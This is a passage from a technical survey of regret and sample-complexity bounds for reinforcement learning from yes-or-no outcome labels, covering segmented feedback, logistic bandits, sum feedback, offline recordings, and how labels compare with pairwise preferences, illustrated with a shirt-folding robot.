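The agent has about SA combinations of starting state and action to test, so it can spend about mN/(SA) labels on each. These labels provide about one unit of evidence when Δ is √(SA/(mNμ′(x))). A gap of that size is just small enough to miss, and a wrong action then costs mΔ points per episode. Over N episodes the regret is about

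N · mΔ = √(SAmN / μ′(x))

Since 1/μ′(x) is always larger than exp(x), this is at least exp(H·r_max/2m) · √(SAmN). With one label per episode (m = 1), it becomes exp(H·r_max/2) · √(SAN). The published theorem's exponent is slightly smaller because its proof bounds the slope at x − Δ by the slope at (1 − c₀)x. The upper bound for SegBiTS also contains exp(H·r_max/2m), so the two bounds have nearly the same exponential factor.

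However, the proof for this example has a gap because it includes only the evidence from labels. The agent also sees which states it visits, and only the right action leads to the good state, so an agent that knows the transitions could find the right actions without any labels. The argument works if the agent's actions have no effect on the state.

Liu and colleagues use an example with this property. The next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and an action is a list of d − 1 plus or minus signs. Each wrong sign lowers the reward for that step by an amount small enough to keep every segment's score within ½ of the maximum, so the slope varies by a factor of less than 1.7. This removes c₀ and gives a lower bound of order exp(H·r_max/2m) · d√(mN) for r_max of at least ½.

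Both theorems apply only after a number of episodes that is itself exponential in H·r_max/m. With 9 states, 5 actions, 100 steps, r_max = 0.5 and c₀ = 0.1, the theorem of Du and colleagues needs about 4 × 10²² episodes when m = 1. If the wrong actions lower the score by a tenth, an agent with fewer episodes may still lose that tenth in most of them, because its labels provide almost no evidence of the difference.

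### Cutting the episode into segments

With more segments, each label covers fewer steps, so its score stays closer to the steep part of the curve. The table shows the effect for 100 steps and r_max = 0.5. The last column includes the √m from the lower bound.

| Segments (m) | Highest score of a segment | exp(H·r_max/2m) | exp(H·r_max/2m) · √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 148 | 332 |
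| 10 | 5 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first few cuts. The last column is smallest when m = H·r_max, which is 50 here, so labelling every step would be slightly worse than labelling every second step.

Du and colleagues used these values of r_max and H in their experiment with SegBiTS, and varied the number of segments from 1 to 100. In each state, one of five actions leads to a good state with probability 0.9 and to a bad state with probability 0.1. The other four actions reverse these probabilities. The agent earns 0.5 for each step in a good state and loses 0.5 for each step in a bad one. Over 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased, with both known and unknown transitions.

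The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but cannot confirm the exponential rate over the whole range. As m falls from 20 to 1, the theoretical factor grows about 20 billion times. But the worst possible policy loses only 79 points per episode, so regret after 30,000 episodes cannot exceed 2.4 million.

The environment does show how completely labels can saturate. If the agent chose its actions at random, a whole-episode label would be 1 about once in 700,000 episodes, so a run of 30,000 episodes would probably contain only zeros. With each episode split into 20 segments, about a quarter of the labels would be 1.

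With sum feedback, extra segments barely help. Du and colleagues prove bounds in which the number of segments, m, appears only inside a logarithm. Suppose each step adds independent noise with variance 1. One total for 100 steps then has noise variance 100. Each of 20 subtotals has variance of only 5, but adding them up brings the variance back to 100. In the sum-feedback experiment, regret was almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m.

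Yes-or-no labels do not add up in this way, so cutting an episode into segments can help a lot or hurt. Suppose the agent must estimate a trajectory's total score with a standard error of 0.1, and each segment contributes equally. If the total is 50, this takes about 5 × 10²³ repeats with one label per episode, but only about 28,500 with 20 labels per episode. If the total is 0, one label per episode is already as informative as a label can be. The estimate then takes 400 repeats with one label and 8,000 with 20, because each extra label adds its own randomness.

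Liu and colleagues also let the agent choose where to cut each episode after seeing the trajectory. Their regret bound contains the sum of 1/μ′(ℓ·r_max) over the segments, where ℓ is a segment's length, so long segments dominate the sum. With 100 steps and r_max = 0.1, the sum is 301 for two halves and 1,121 for segments of 70 and 30 steps. Equal lengths are therefore best for this bound. But the bound assumes that every step could earn r_max, so choosing cuts based on the segments' actual scores might still help.

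In the hard example, a stricter inspector would help as much as extra labels. All the scores there are close to H·r_max, so if the inspector raised the pass mark by that amount, about half the episodes would pass and the factor exp(H·r_max/2) would shrink to about 2. This works less well when scores vary widely, because no single pass mark is then informative about all of them.

### The exponential inside κ

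The regret bound of Chatterji and colleagues grows exponentially with B, because it contains √κ and κ grows as exp(B). Under the rescaled direct map, B has to be at least H·r_max·√(SA) if every weight can be as large as r_max. For a robot with 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and r_max = 1, B is about 32 and √κ is about 7 million.

Most of this comes from limiting only the length of w, which allows weight vectors with a few huge entries that the robot's rewards could never produce. Limiting each weight separately, as Du and colleagues do in their analysis, keeps every score at or below 10 and reduces the corresponding factor to about 148. The factor still grows as exp(H·r_max/2).

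The bound is polynomial in H only if B stays fixed as episodes get longer, so that each step matters less. This is plausible when the extra steps are finer movements. A robot that takes 50 commands a second instead of 5 uses ten times as many steps to fold a shirt, but the range of possible scores for the fold need not be wider. If the robot uses the extra steps to fold more shirts, and each shirt adds points, the range of scores grows with H.

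### The same example with a different objective

The lower bounds concern lost score. When regret counts lost successes, the hard example becomes easy. Neither Du and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues make this comparison, but it follows directly from the calculation above. With one label per episode, a wrong action lowers the score by Δ and the chance of success by only about μ′(x)Δ. Multiplying the regret in score by this slope gives

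μ′(x) · √(SAN/μ′(x)) = √(SAN · μ′(x))

Saturation therefore increases one kind of regret and reduces the other by the same factor. The table shows both for 10 state-action pairs and 100 million episodes, leaving out constants.

| Highest score (H·r_max) | Slope μ′ | Regret in score | Regret in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 71,000 | 14,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 388,000 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 4,700,000 | 210 |

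The environment from the segment experiment shows a similar contrast. A policy that takes the right action only 70% of the time has an expected score of about 16, compared with 40 for the best policy. Yet with one label per episode, it succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Over 30,000 episodes, it scores about 700,000 points less than the best policy but has only about 30 fewer successes.

If people only want a label of 1, the agent has almost nothing left to learn at this point. If they value the extra 24 points, they need information that these labels don't provide.

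Research on pairwise preferences has changed its objective in a similar way. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), earlier regret bounds contained exp(R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward, and later work avoided this factor by measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) is about the same factor.

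### Removing κ from the main term

Work on logistic bandits, where regret measures the lost probability of a 1, supports the calculation for successes. Faury and colleagues proved a regret bound that grows as d√N + κd², where κ is larger for flatter curves, so a flatter curve barely raises the bound once N is much larger than κ²d². Earlier bounds grew as κd√N, which suggested that a flatter curve always means more regret.

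Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, went further and showed that a flat curve can reduce regret in the long run. Their main term is

d√(N/κ⋆), where κ⋆ = 1/μ′(score of the best option)

This equals d√(N · μ′), so it depends on the slope in the same way as the calculation above. They also proved a matching lower bound when the options form a sphere and N is at least d²κ⋆. If the best advertisement gets one click per thousand views, κ⋆ is about 1,000, and the main term is about 32 times smaller than d√N.

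The proof uses the actual slope at each chosen option, while cruder proofs use the worst value of the slope. The regret in one round is roughly the error in the score times the slope at the chosen option. The design matrix also weights each past label by its slope. Adding up the regret over all rounds gives d times the square root of the sum of the slopes. In the long run the agent mostly chooses options close to the best one, so that sum is about N/κ⋆.

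The proof leaves a second term for the curvature of μ, which can be as large as κd² in the worst case. This term is zero or negative for positive scores, because μ bends downwards there. Every score in the hard example of Du and colleagues is positive, so saturation does not add a κd² term in that example.

Under the success objective, saturation is more serious at very low scores, where almost every attempt fails. Abeille and colleagues call options *detrimental* if they are much worse than the best one and almost always get a 0. Choosing one adds a lot of regret, and its label provides little information. If there are only a few, the agent can discard them quickly, and the second term grows as d² + dK, where K is their number. But they cite a construction by Dong and co-authors with so many uninformative options that regret grows in proportion to N, if κ is large enough compared with N.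 The robot that must find one right sequence out of a million has the same problem.

Later papers have not removed κ completely. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) studies labels with more than two possible values, and its algorithm begins with an exploration phase whose regret can grow in proportion to κ. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) analyses the quality of the agent's final recommendation, rather than its losses along the way, using self-concordance lemmas from Faury and colleagues and from Abeille and colleagues.

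*Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) considers a finite list of options in each round. Its regret bound grows as κ√(dN), which improves the dependence on d but brings κ back into the main term. The paper also cites an algorithm whose main term is √(dN), without κ, but that algorithm needs the options to vary enough between rounds.

### From single choices to episodes

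Nobody seems to have extended the improved dependence on κ to whole episodes with the success objective. Chatterji and colleagues prove a regret bound that multiplies √N by √κ. Elahi and colleagues have a much larger factor, although they assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Their agent maximises the expected grade, which is the chance of success when there are only two grades. Their bound contains exp(4B)/η, where η is exp(−4B)/2, so the regret can grow as exp(8B), or roughly κ⁸ with two grades. In their experiments, they avoided these constants by using a confidence width that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes.

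The bandit results apply directly in one special case. Suppose the cloth never slips, the agent knows where every action leads, and every episode starts in the same state. Each sequence of actions then produces one known trajectory, so choosing a sequence is the same as choosing an option in a logistic bandit. The regret is about d√(N/κ⋆), plus the regret from ruling out trajectories that almost always fail.

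When transitions are random, one policy can produce trajectories on both the flat and the steep parts of the curve. For example, a policy that usually scores 10 may occasionally score 0 after the cloth slips. The average slope over the policy's trajectories would then have to replace the slope at the best score. The proof by Abeille and colleagues seems to extend to this average when the transitions are known. When they are unknown, the bound by Chatterji and colleagues includes a separate term of order √N for learning them, which does not depend on how flat the curve is.

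Computation would remain a problem even in the special case. The practical version of the algorithm by Abeille and colleagues solves one convex problem for every option before each choice. For a robot that chooses among four actions at each of ten steps, that is about a million problems per episode.

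## When labels follow other rules

The guarantees so far assume that the inspector's labels are logistic. Learning is easier if every step adds its own share to the chance of success, because ordinary least squares is then enough. It can be much harder if one mistake ruins the whole episode, since the number of episodes the agent needs may grow exponentially with H.

### When the chance of success is a sum

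Suppose the inspector films each attempt but checks only one of the ten steps, picked at random, and passes the shirt if the robot did that step correctly. A robot that does seven steps correctly passes 70% of the time. Each correct step adds 10 percentage points to the chance of passing, whatever happens at the other steps, so that chance is a sum of hidden per-step rewards. The label is a form of sum feedback in which all the noise comes from the inspector's random choice of step.

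Under this rule the success objective and the score objective are the same, so a Markov policy is good enough. The labels also never saturate, because a correct step is worth as much in an excellent attempt as in a poor one. But the shares add up to at most 1, so a typical step matters less as episodes get longer.

To estimate the rewards, Efroni and colleagues describe episode q by a vector c_q that counts how often the agent took each action in each state. If v_q is the total reward of that episode, the estimate is

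r̂ = (λI + Σ_q c_q c_qᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_q v_q c_q

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. This is a system of SA linear equations, which a computer can solve directly. The vectors contain what the agent actually did, not what it expected its policy to do, so mistakes about the transitions don't distort the reward estimates.

If each step can earn up to 1 and the agent knows the transitions, an optimistic algorithm has regret of order SAH√N. The version that samples the weights needs far less computation, but its bound is (SA)^{3/2}H√N. If the agent also has to learn the transitions, the bound becomes S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√N, provided that SA is at least H. For 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the factors in front of √N are 800, about 7,200 and about 101,000. An episode can earn at most 10 points, so regret can't exceed 10 per episode, and the last bound falls below that limit only after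 about 100 million episodes.

These rates assume that the noise comes from H separate rewards, which gives the total a standard deviation of at most √H/2. A yes-or-no label on the same scale is either 0 or H, so its standard deviation can reach H/2. When the transitions are known, the optimistic bound still holds with this extra noise. Raising λ from H to H² in the proof gives SAH√N again, because the original bound was loose by a factor of √H. Dividing by H gives the bound in lost successes, which is SA√N, or 80√N for this robot.

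Counting visits to each state is impractical when there are too many states to list. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that d known features describe each state and action, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Its bound for sum feedback is √(d⁵H⁷N), up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of states. With ten features and ten steps, the bound is a million times √N.

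A single sampled set of weights is optimistic in only some episodes, so Cassel and colleagues' algorithm draws about ln(N/δ) sets, where δ is the allowed failure probability, plans with each one, and plays the policy with the highest predicted reward. If each draw were optimistic 12% of the time, as in the proof for SegBiTS, the chance that none of a hundred independent draws was optimistic would be less than three in a million. Cassel and colleagues also give a method that adjusts the policy gradually, as language-model training does, but its bound grows faster with H than the first algorithm's does. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lancewicki and Mansour that also uses policy optimisation for sum feedback.

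### Learning from recorded attempts

Sometimes the agent can't try actions itself and must learn from a fixed set of labelled recordings. Ren and Xie work out how many recordings it needs when the label's mean is a sum over steps. Their hard example is a chain of H steps with two actions at each step and deterministic transitions. At each step, the right action gives a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the wrong one gives (1 − Δ)/2. The label is positive with probability R/H, where R is the total reward. The actions in the recordings are chosen at random.

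A wrong action at one step lowers the chance of a positive label by Δ/H. To find the right action at that step, the agent can compare the rate of positive labels in the half of its n recordings that contain one action with the rate in the half that contain the other. The standard error of this comparison is about 1/√n, so the agent needs about H²/Δ² recordings. With far fewer, it chooses the wrong action at a sizeable fraction of the steps, and its score falls by an amount of order HΔ. If ε is that loss, the number of recordings needed is of order H⁴/ε².

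The same calculation shows the benefit of better feedback on this chain. The last column leaves out constants and uses H = 10 and ε = 0.5 (a loss of 5 percentage points in success rate).

| Feedback on each recording | Recordings needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A separate yes or no for each step | H²/ε² | 400 |
| The total of those H separate labels | H³/ε² | 4,000 |
| One yes or no for the whole episode | H⁴/ε² | 40,000 |

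Adding up the per-step labels increases the data needed by a factor of H, because the total includes the noise from all the other steps. Replacing the total with a single coin flip increases the data needed by another factor of H. Ren and Xie report a gap of only one factor of H because they compare H⁴/ε² with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for per-step rewards, which comes from harder problems than this chain.

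They also give an algorithm that reaches the H⁴/ε² rate. It is pessimistic because the agent can't collect new data to correct an inflated estimate. It searches for rewards and values that fit the recordings reasonably well but make its current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour, and then moves the policy towards the actions that still look good.

The number of recordings also grows in proportion to C, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the recordings contain it. The fact that single actions matter, and not whole trajectories, goes back to Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. Let g be the error in the fitted reward at each step. A sharpened form of their inequality states that

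(expected sum of g under the policy)² ≤ H · C · (average squared sum of g in the recordings)

So if the fitted rewards predict the recorded totals well, they also predict the policy's expected total well. In the earlier example of random play with ten steps and four actions, C is 4, so the factor H · C is 40. The corresponding factor is about a million for a method that needs recordings of complete trajectories.

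Outcome labels can match step-by-step supervision in the sense that the difference is a power of H rather than an exponential, provided the candidate reward functions include the true one and the recordings cover what a good policy does. Ren and Xie read the result as a hint that the advantage of step-by-step supervision in practice may come from the algorithms people use, not from information missing from the labels. The argument depends on the label's mean being a sum, so it does not apply to every pass-or-fail task.

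### Large classes of reward functions

The agent may not have a short list of features. Chen and colleagues let it search a class of candidate reward functions, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent, and a class of candidate value functions, which predict future reward. The expected label is still a sum of per-step rewards, but each reward can be a complicated function of the state and action.

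In each round, the agent picks a reward function R and a value function f together. It chooses the pair that maximises

λ · f(start) − (disagreement between f and R) − (squared error of R on the labels)

The first term favours optimistic values, and λ sets how much that optimism counts. The second measures how closely the value of each action matches its reward plus the expected value of the next state. The agent then plays H episodes per round. In episode h, it takes the actions that f ranks highest for the first h steps, then switches to a fixed reference policy. Neighbouring episodes differ only in how the agent picks one action, so their labels help isolate what that choice contributes.

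If the total reward is between 0 and 1, as it is for a chance of success, the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best policy is of order

C_cov · d · H³/ε²

where d is roughly the number of parameters in the function classes. *Coverability*, C_cov, measures how many different places the agent's policies can reach. To compute it, take each pair of state and action at a given step, find the highest probability with which any candidate policy reaches that pair, and add these probabilities up. C_cov is the largest such sum over the H steps.

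With 20 states and 4 actions, C_cov is at most 80. It can be much smaller than the number of states. If the cloth lands at random in one of a billion positions, C_cov is only 4, because no policy can make any position more likely. But if the state records the robot's entire history and nothing is random, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so ten steps with four actions give a C_cov of about a million.

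If the state contains the whole history, any labelling rule can be written as a sum of per-step rewards, because the last step's reward can be the entire chance of success. The theorem then applies, but coverability may be so large that the guarantee is useless.

For the robot with 20 states, d = 80 and ε = 0.05 give about 2.6 billion episodes before constants and logarithms. The bound is only about H times larger than the bound for a comparable algorithm that receives per-step rewards, so the number of extra episodes needed to learn from outcome labels can be modest. It also doesn't depend on the shape of the reward functions, unlike the earlier bound by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, which used the eluder dimension.

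However, the candidate functions have to be very accurate. If the best candidates are wrong by up to η at each state and action, the bound on the shortfall increases by about C_cov · H² · η. For this robot that is 8,000η, so an error of 0.0001 could lower the success rate by 80 percentage points. This is a worst case, but it shows how much the theorem relies on a class that contains the true function.

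The computation is also hard, because the measure of disagreement contains its own optimisation problem. Chen and colleagues avoid this when transitions are not random. The reward at each step then equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so a value function alone predicts the label. The agent can fit the value function directly and needs only one episode per round, but the bound on the number of episodes grows as H⁴ instead of H³.

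### Why not fit the rewards first?

Chen and colleagues give an example where a simpler method fails forever. The method fits rewards to the labels, then runs an ordinary optimistic algorithm as if those rewards had been observed. In the example, the robot makes a first fold, where its choice doesn't matter, and then folds the collar in one of two ways, A or B. There are only two candidate reward functions.

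| | First fold | Collar A | Collar B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A robot that has tried only B can't distinguish the candidates, because both predict 0.39. If the fit yields the wrong rewards, B looks better, and the robot keeps choosing B.

Optimism doesn't make the robot try A here, because the values it is optimistic about have to agree with the wrong rewards. An inflated candidate value function predicts 0.59 and ranks B above A, while the correct one predicts 0.40 and ranks A first. Measured against the wrong rewards, the correct function has a squared error of 0.08 per episode and the inflated one 0.04, so any data that rule out the inflated function also rule out the correct one. The robot loses 0.01 successes per episode, or 10,000 over a million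 episodes.

Choosing the rewards and values together solves the problem. Only two combinations agree fully with the data on B. The correct one predicts 0.40 and the wrong one 0.39, so once the data have ruled out the inflated predictions, the optimistic robot tries A. The labels on A then show which combination is correct.

The example is somewhat artificial, since the two reward functions tie on every recorded episode and the proof assumes that fitting always selects the wrong one. Breaking ties at random would probably get the agent unstuck. Still, the example shows that a reward model can fit every label the agent has seen and keep the agent from collecting the label that would expose the model's error.

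### When the total hides a clue

Coverability can be large even in problems that are easy with per-step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct one with only two steps and known transitions. Each action a is an arrow of length 1 in a space with d dimensions, and one of the available arrows, v, is the right answer. The state at the second step records which arrow the agent chose at the first. The hidden rewards are

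r₁ = ⅓ [1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − ⅔)]

r₂ = ⅓ [1 − a·v]

The product a·v is 1 if the agent picks the right arrow and gets smaller as its choice points further away from v. The second reward therefore shows how close the guess was. An agent that sees both rewards can find a policy within ε of the best after about d²/ε² episodes.

In the total, the two a·v terms cancel:

r₁ + r₂ = ⅔ + ⅓ max(0, a·v − ⅔)

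The arrows are far enough apart that a·v is at most ⅔ for every wrong one. The chance of a positive label is 67% for every wrong arrow and 78% for the right one, so the agent can't tell from the labels how close a wrong arrow is to the right one. It has to test the arrows one at a time, and their number can grow exponentially with d. The construction allows about 600 million arrows for d = 100 and 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200. With per-step rewards and ε = 0.1, the corresponding numbers of episodes are 1 million and 4 million, leaving out constants.

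The missing clue is an instance of potential shaping, which can't be detected from labels on whole episodes. The first reward adds a·v/3 for moving to a state, and every action in that state then subtracts the same amount. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, but here it guides the agent towards that policy.

The result doesn't contradict the general upper bound. Every arrow leads to its own state, so coverability is at least the number of arrows.

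### The combination lock

The worst case is a rule that requires every step to succeed. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, and the agent sets them one after another, each up or down. The label is 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a random attempt opens the lock about once in a million tries.

Ren and Xie prove that if an agent has n recordings of random play, its expected shortfall on the worst combination is at least

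¼ (1 − n · 2^{1−H})

With H = 20, the agent needs at least 2¹⁸ = 262,144 recordings to bring the shortfall below 1/8. The formula understates the shortfall. With 100,000 recordings, it gives a shortfall of at least 0.20, but in 91% of such datasets no attempt opened the lock, and the agent's best guess among the untried combinations is then right about once in 950,000 times.

The recordings contain each position of each switch about half the time, so they cover single actions well, and the ratio C is only 2. That coverage would be excellent if the label were a sum. But under the all-or-nothing rule, the agent needs to see the complete combination, which random play almost never produces.

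Other kinds of feedback on the same lock show how much depends on the rule.

| Feedback after each attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each switch | 1 |
| The number of right switches | 20 at most |
| One bit, which is 1 with probability equal to the fraction of right switches | About 6,400 |
| One bit, where each wrong switch halves the chance of a 1 | About 40,000 |
| One bit, which is 1 only if every switch is right | About 524,000 on average |

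If the agent sees the number of right switches, it can flip one switch at a time and see whether the number rises or falls. If it instead sees a label whose chance of being 1 equals the fraction of right switches, each switch changes that chance by 5 percentage points. After 6,400 random attempts, this difference is four times its standard error, so the agent can set all 20 switches with little risk of a mistake.

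If each wrong switch halves the chance of success, random play succeeds only 0.3% of the time, but a given switch is right in two thirds of the successes. About 128 successes are enough to see this pattern, and random play needs about 40,000 attempts to produce them. The number of attempts needed still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 4/3 for each extra switch.

With the all-or-nothing rule, an agent that chooses its own attempts can avoid repeats, but it still has to try half the combinations on average, like the robot that needed one exact sequence of ten actions.

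The lock is easy if the agent starts out nearly competent. A policy that sets each switch correctly 90% of the time opens the lock in 12% of its attempts, and a single success reveals the whole combination.

### Two coefficients for rules in between

Ren and Xie try to separate manageable rules from hopeless ones when the agent learns from recordings. They assume the agent knows the rule that combines the hidden per-step rewards into a chance of success, but not the rewards themselves. Two coefficients, which can be called the *label coefficient* and the *planning coefficient*, then determine how much data the agent needs.

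The label coefficient measures how well the labels distinguish different hidden rewards. For two candidate reward functions r and r′, let P_r(τ) and P_r′(τ) be the chances of success that they predict for a trajectory. The coefficient is the largest value, over all such pairs, of

Σ_h E[(r_h − r′_h)²] / E[(P_r(τ) − P_r′(τ))²]

where E is the average over the recordings. A large value means that two very different sets of rewards predict almost the same labels. In the lock, take two combinations that differ in all 20 switches. The numerator is 20. The predictions differ only on the two attempts that open one lock or the other, so the denominator is 2/2²⁰, and the ratio is about 10 million. If the chance of success is the fraction of right switches, the denominator is 1/20 and the ratio is only 400.

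This is close to the exact number of recordings needed to recover the hidden rewards. Ren and Xie prove that the squared error of the best-fitting rewards is at most proportional to the coefficient divided by the number of recordings. They also prove that no method can reliably tell a pair of candidates apart with many fewer recordings than that pair's ratio requires.

But an agent doesn't always need to recover the rewards. When the label's mean is a sum of rewards, moving points from step 1 to step 2 changes neither the labels nor the best policy. This makes the coefficient's denominator zero and the coefficient infinite, even though an agent can learn from sums. Ren and Xie handle sums with the inequality from Jia and colleagues instead. So a large label coefficient doesn't prove that the task is hard, though a small one is still a good sign.

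The planning coefficient measures how much of a difference in rewards remains when the agent plans backwards from the end. It has the same numerator, but its denominator compares the values that the two reward functions assign to each action, given the same predictions about what follows. When rewards are summed, what follows adds the same amount to both values, and that amount cancels in the comparison, so the coefficient is 1.

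For the lock, the value of setting a switch correctly is the chance that all the remaining switches are also set correctly. If this chance is at least p wherever the agent plans, the coefficient is at most 1/p². A policy that is right 90% of the time at each of the 19 later switches gives p = 0.135 and a limit of about 55. Random play gives p = 2⁻¹⁹ and a limit of about 3 × 10¹¹. The limit has to hold for every policy the algorithm might consider, so a competent final policy isn't enough.

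When both coefficients are moderate, the agent can get within ε of the best policy with a number of recordings of order

L² (C_label · C · H² + C_plan · H⁴) / ε²

Here L limits how sharply the rule responds to the reward at one step. The theorem also requires the rule to combine the current reward u with the value v of everything that follows as a(u) · v + b(u), where a(u) lies between 0 and 1 and neither a nor b makes sudden jumps. The value then depends on the future only through its average, which makes it possible to plan backwards. The examples below include rules that fail these conditions and rules that meet them but are still hard.

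| Rule | Does it have the required form? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rewards | Yes | The cost grows only as a power of H |
| All steps must succeed | Yes | Both coefficients can grow exponentially |
| Rewards stop counting after the first one that isn't positive | No, because a(u) jumps from 0 to 1 | Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give the same outcome as ten rewards of 0.1 |
| The best single step decides | No | One excellent step hides all the others |
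| Logistic function of a sum | No | The value of an action depends on the running score |

The last row follows from a short calculation. If the chance of success would be v without the current step, a step worth u points multiplies the odds by exp(u), and the new chance is

exp(u) · v / (1 − v + exp(u) · v)

This is a straight line in v only when u is 0, so the theorem doesn't cover the logistic labels of Chatterji and colleagues. Those labels are still learnable with a moderate B, which shows that the theorem's conditions are sufficient for learning but not necessary.

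A designer also has to know the rule in advance. That may be the hardest condition to meet with human inspectors, because until an inspector sees a shirt with a loose thread, they may not know whether it should lose a few points or fail outright.

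## A verdict on one trajectory and a preference between two

An inspector who can't decide whether a loose thread should fail a shirt may still easily tell which of two shirts is better folded. This judgment is called a pairwise preference, and the robot has to fold two shirts before the inspector can give one.

Let z₁ and z₂ be the scores of two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂. The models for the two kinds of feedback are

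P(τ₁ gets a label of 1) = μ(z₁)

P(the inspector prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = μ(z₁ − z₂)

The formula for preferences is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which this research usually assumes. If two attempts score 2 and 1, they pass 88% and 73% of the time, and the inspector prefers the better one 73% of the time. A preference therefore works like a label whose pass mark is the score of the other attempt. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) note the same similarity in *Dueling RL*. They describe a pair of trajectories by the difference between their feature vectors, so their model has almost the same form as the label model.

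Yes-or-no labels give information about how high the scores are, which no number of preferences can provide. But preferences can be far more efficient at showing which of two attempts is better, especially when nearly every attempt passes.

### From labels to preferences

An agent that has only labels can turn some of them into preferences. Suppose it gets independent labels for τ₁ and τ₂, and keeps the pair only if the labels differ. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success, τ₁ alone passes with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and τ₂ alone passes with probability p₂(1 − p₁). In the logistic model p/(1 − p) equals exp(z), so the ratio of these probabilities is

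p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) = exp(z₁ − z₂)

Among the pairs that differ, τ₁ is therefore the one that passed with probability exactly μ(z₁ − z₂), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Statisticians use this identity to analyse tests. In the Rasch model, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is a logistic function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) splits each person's answers into random pairs and keeps the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. In these pairs the person's ability cancels out, which leaves a comparison between the difficulties of the two questions. No answer appears in more than one pair, so the comparisons stay independent. Random pairing discards some information, but averaging the results of several pairings recovers part of it. The largest error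 in the estimated difficulties shrinks as one over the square root of the number of people who answer each question, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) proves a guarantee of the same order for another way of fitting these comparisons.

The same cancellation helps when inspectors apply different standards. If an inspector's leniency adds c to every score, then (z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) is still z₁ − z₂. In the earlier example, no single set of weights could fit the pooled labels of the strict and lenient inspectors. If the robot pairs only labels from the same inspector, one set of weights fits every pair whose labels differ. If an inspector's standard drifts slowly, the robot could pair labels from about the same time.

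The robot must choose both trajectories before it sees either label. Suppose instead that it tries a risky fold only after a safe one fails. The safe fold's label is then 0 in every pair, so whenever the two labels differ, the preference favors the risky fold, even if that fold rarely succeeds.

Discarding the pairs that agree loses little information about the difference between two scores. When the level is unknown, the loss is about 11% of the information about z₁ − z₂ at scores of 0 and 1, and only about 0.5% at scores of 4 and 5. The robot mainly throws away evidence about the level. At scores of 4 and 5, both attempts pass in 97.5% of pairs, and the robot could tell from those pairs that both scores are high.

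### Why the level matters

Preferences can't be turned back into labels, because they depend only on differences between scores. If every score rises by 3 points, every preference keeps the same probability, but the best policy can change.

In the folding example, the robot does best if it chooses the safe fold after a smooth start and the risky fold after a creased one. The table shows how often each policy succeeds when the same number is added to every score.

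| Added to every score | Always safe | Always risky | Safe after a smooth start, risky after a crease |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| +3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With 3 points added, a creased shirt that the robot folds safely has a score of 1 and passes 73% of the time. The risky fold leaves the score at 3 or −1 and passes 61% of the time. The safe fold is now better after either start. Subtracting 3 points instead makes the risky fold better after either start.

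Even with unlimited preferences to learn from, a robot could not tell which row it was in. If it assumed the middle row when the bottom one was true, it would fold about six fewer shirts per hundred than it could. Under the direct feature map, there are nine ways to shift points between ten steps that labels cannot reveal. Preferences cannot reveal these or a tenth, which is to add c to every weight at one step without subtracting it at another.

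Adding 3 to every trajectory's score adds 3 to every policy's expected score, so the ranking of policies under the score objective stays the same. Ren and Xie say that such shifts do not affect policy optimisation, which is correct for their objective, the expected total reward, but not for an agent that maximises its chance of passing.

A few labels are enough to determine the level. The policy that always plays safe passes 50% of the time in the middle row and 86% in the bottom row, a gap of about twice the standard error after eight labels. If both kinds of answer depend on the same scores, an agent could therefore learn the differences in score from preferences and use a few labels to find its position on the curve.

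### How many answers it takes

Suppose the robot wants to know which of two trajectories is better, and it can repeat each as often as it likes. With labels, it compares two pass rates. The difference reaches twice its standard error when the number of labels for each trajectory is about

4 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With preferences, it checks whether the inspector prefers τ₁ more than half the time. This takes about 4q(1 − q)/(q − ½)² comparisons, where q = μ(z₁ − z₂) is the probability that the inspector prefers τ₁.

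| Scores | Chances of success | Labels for each trajectory | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73% | 33 | 15 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 760 | 15 |
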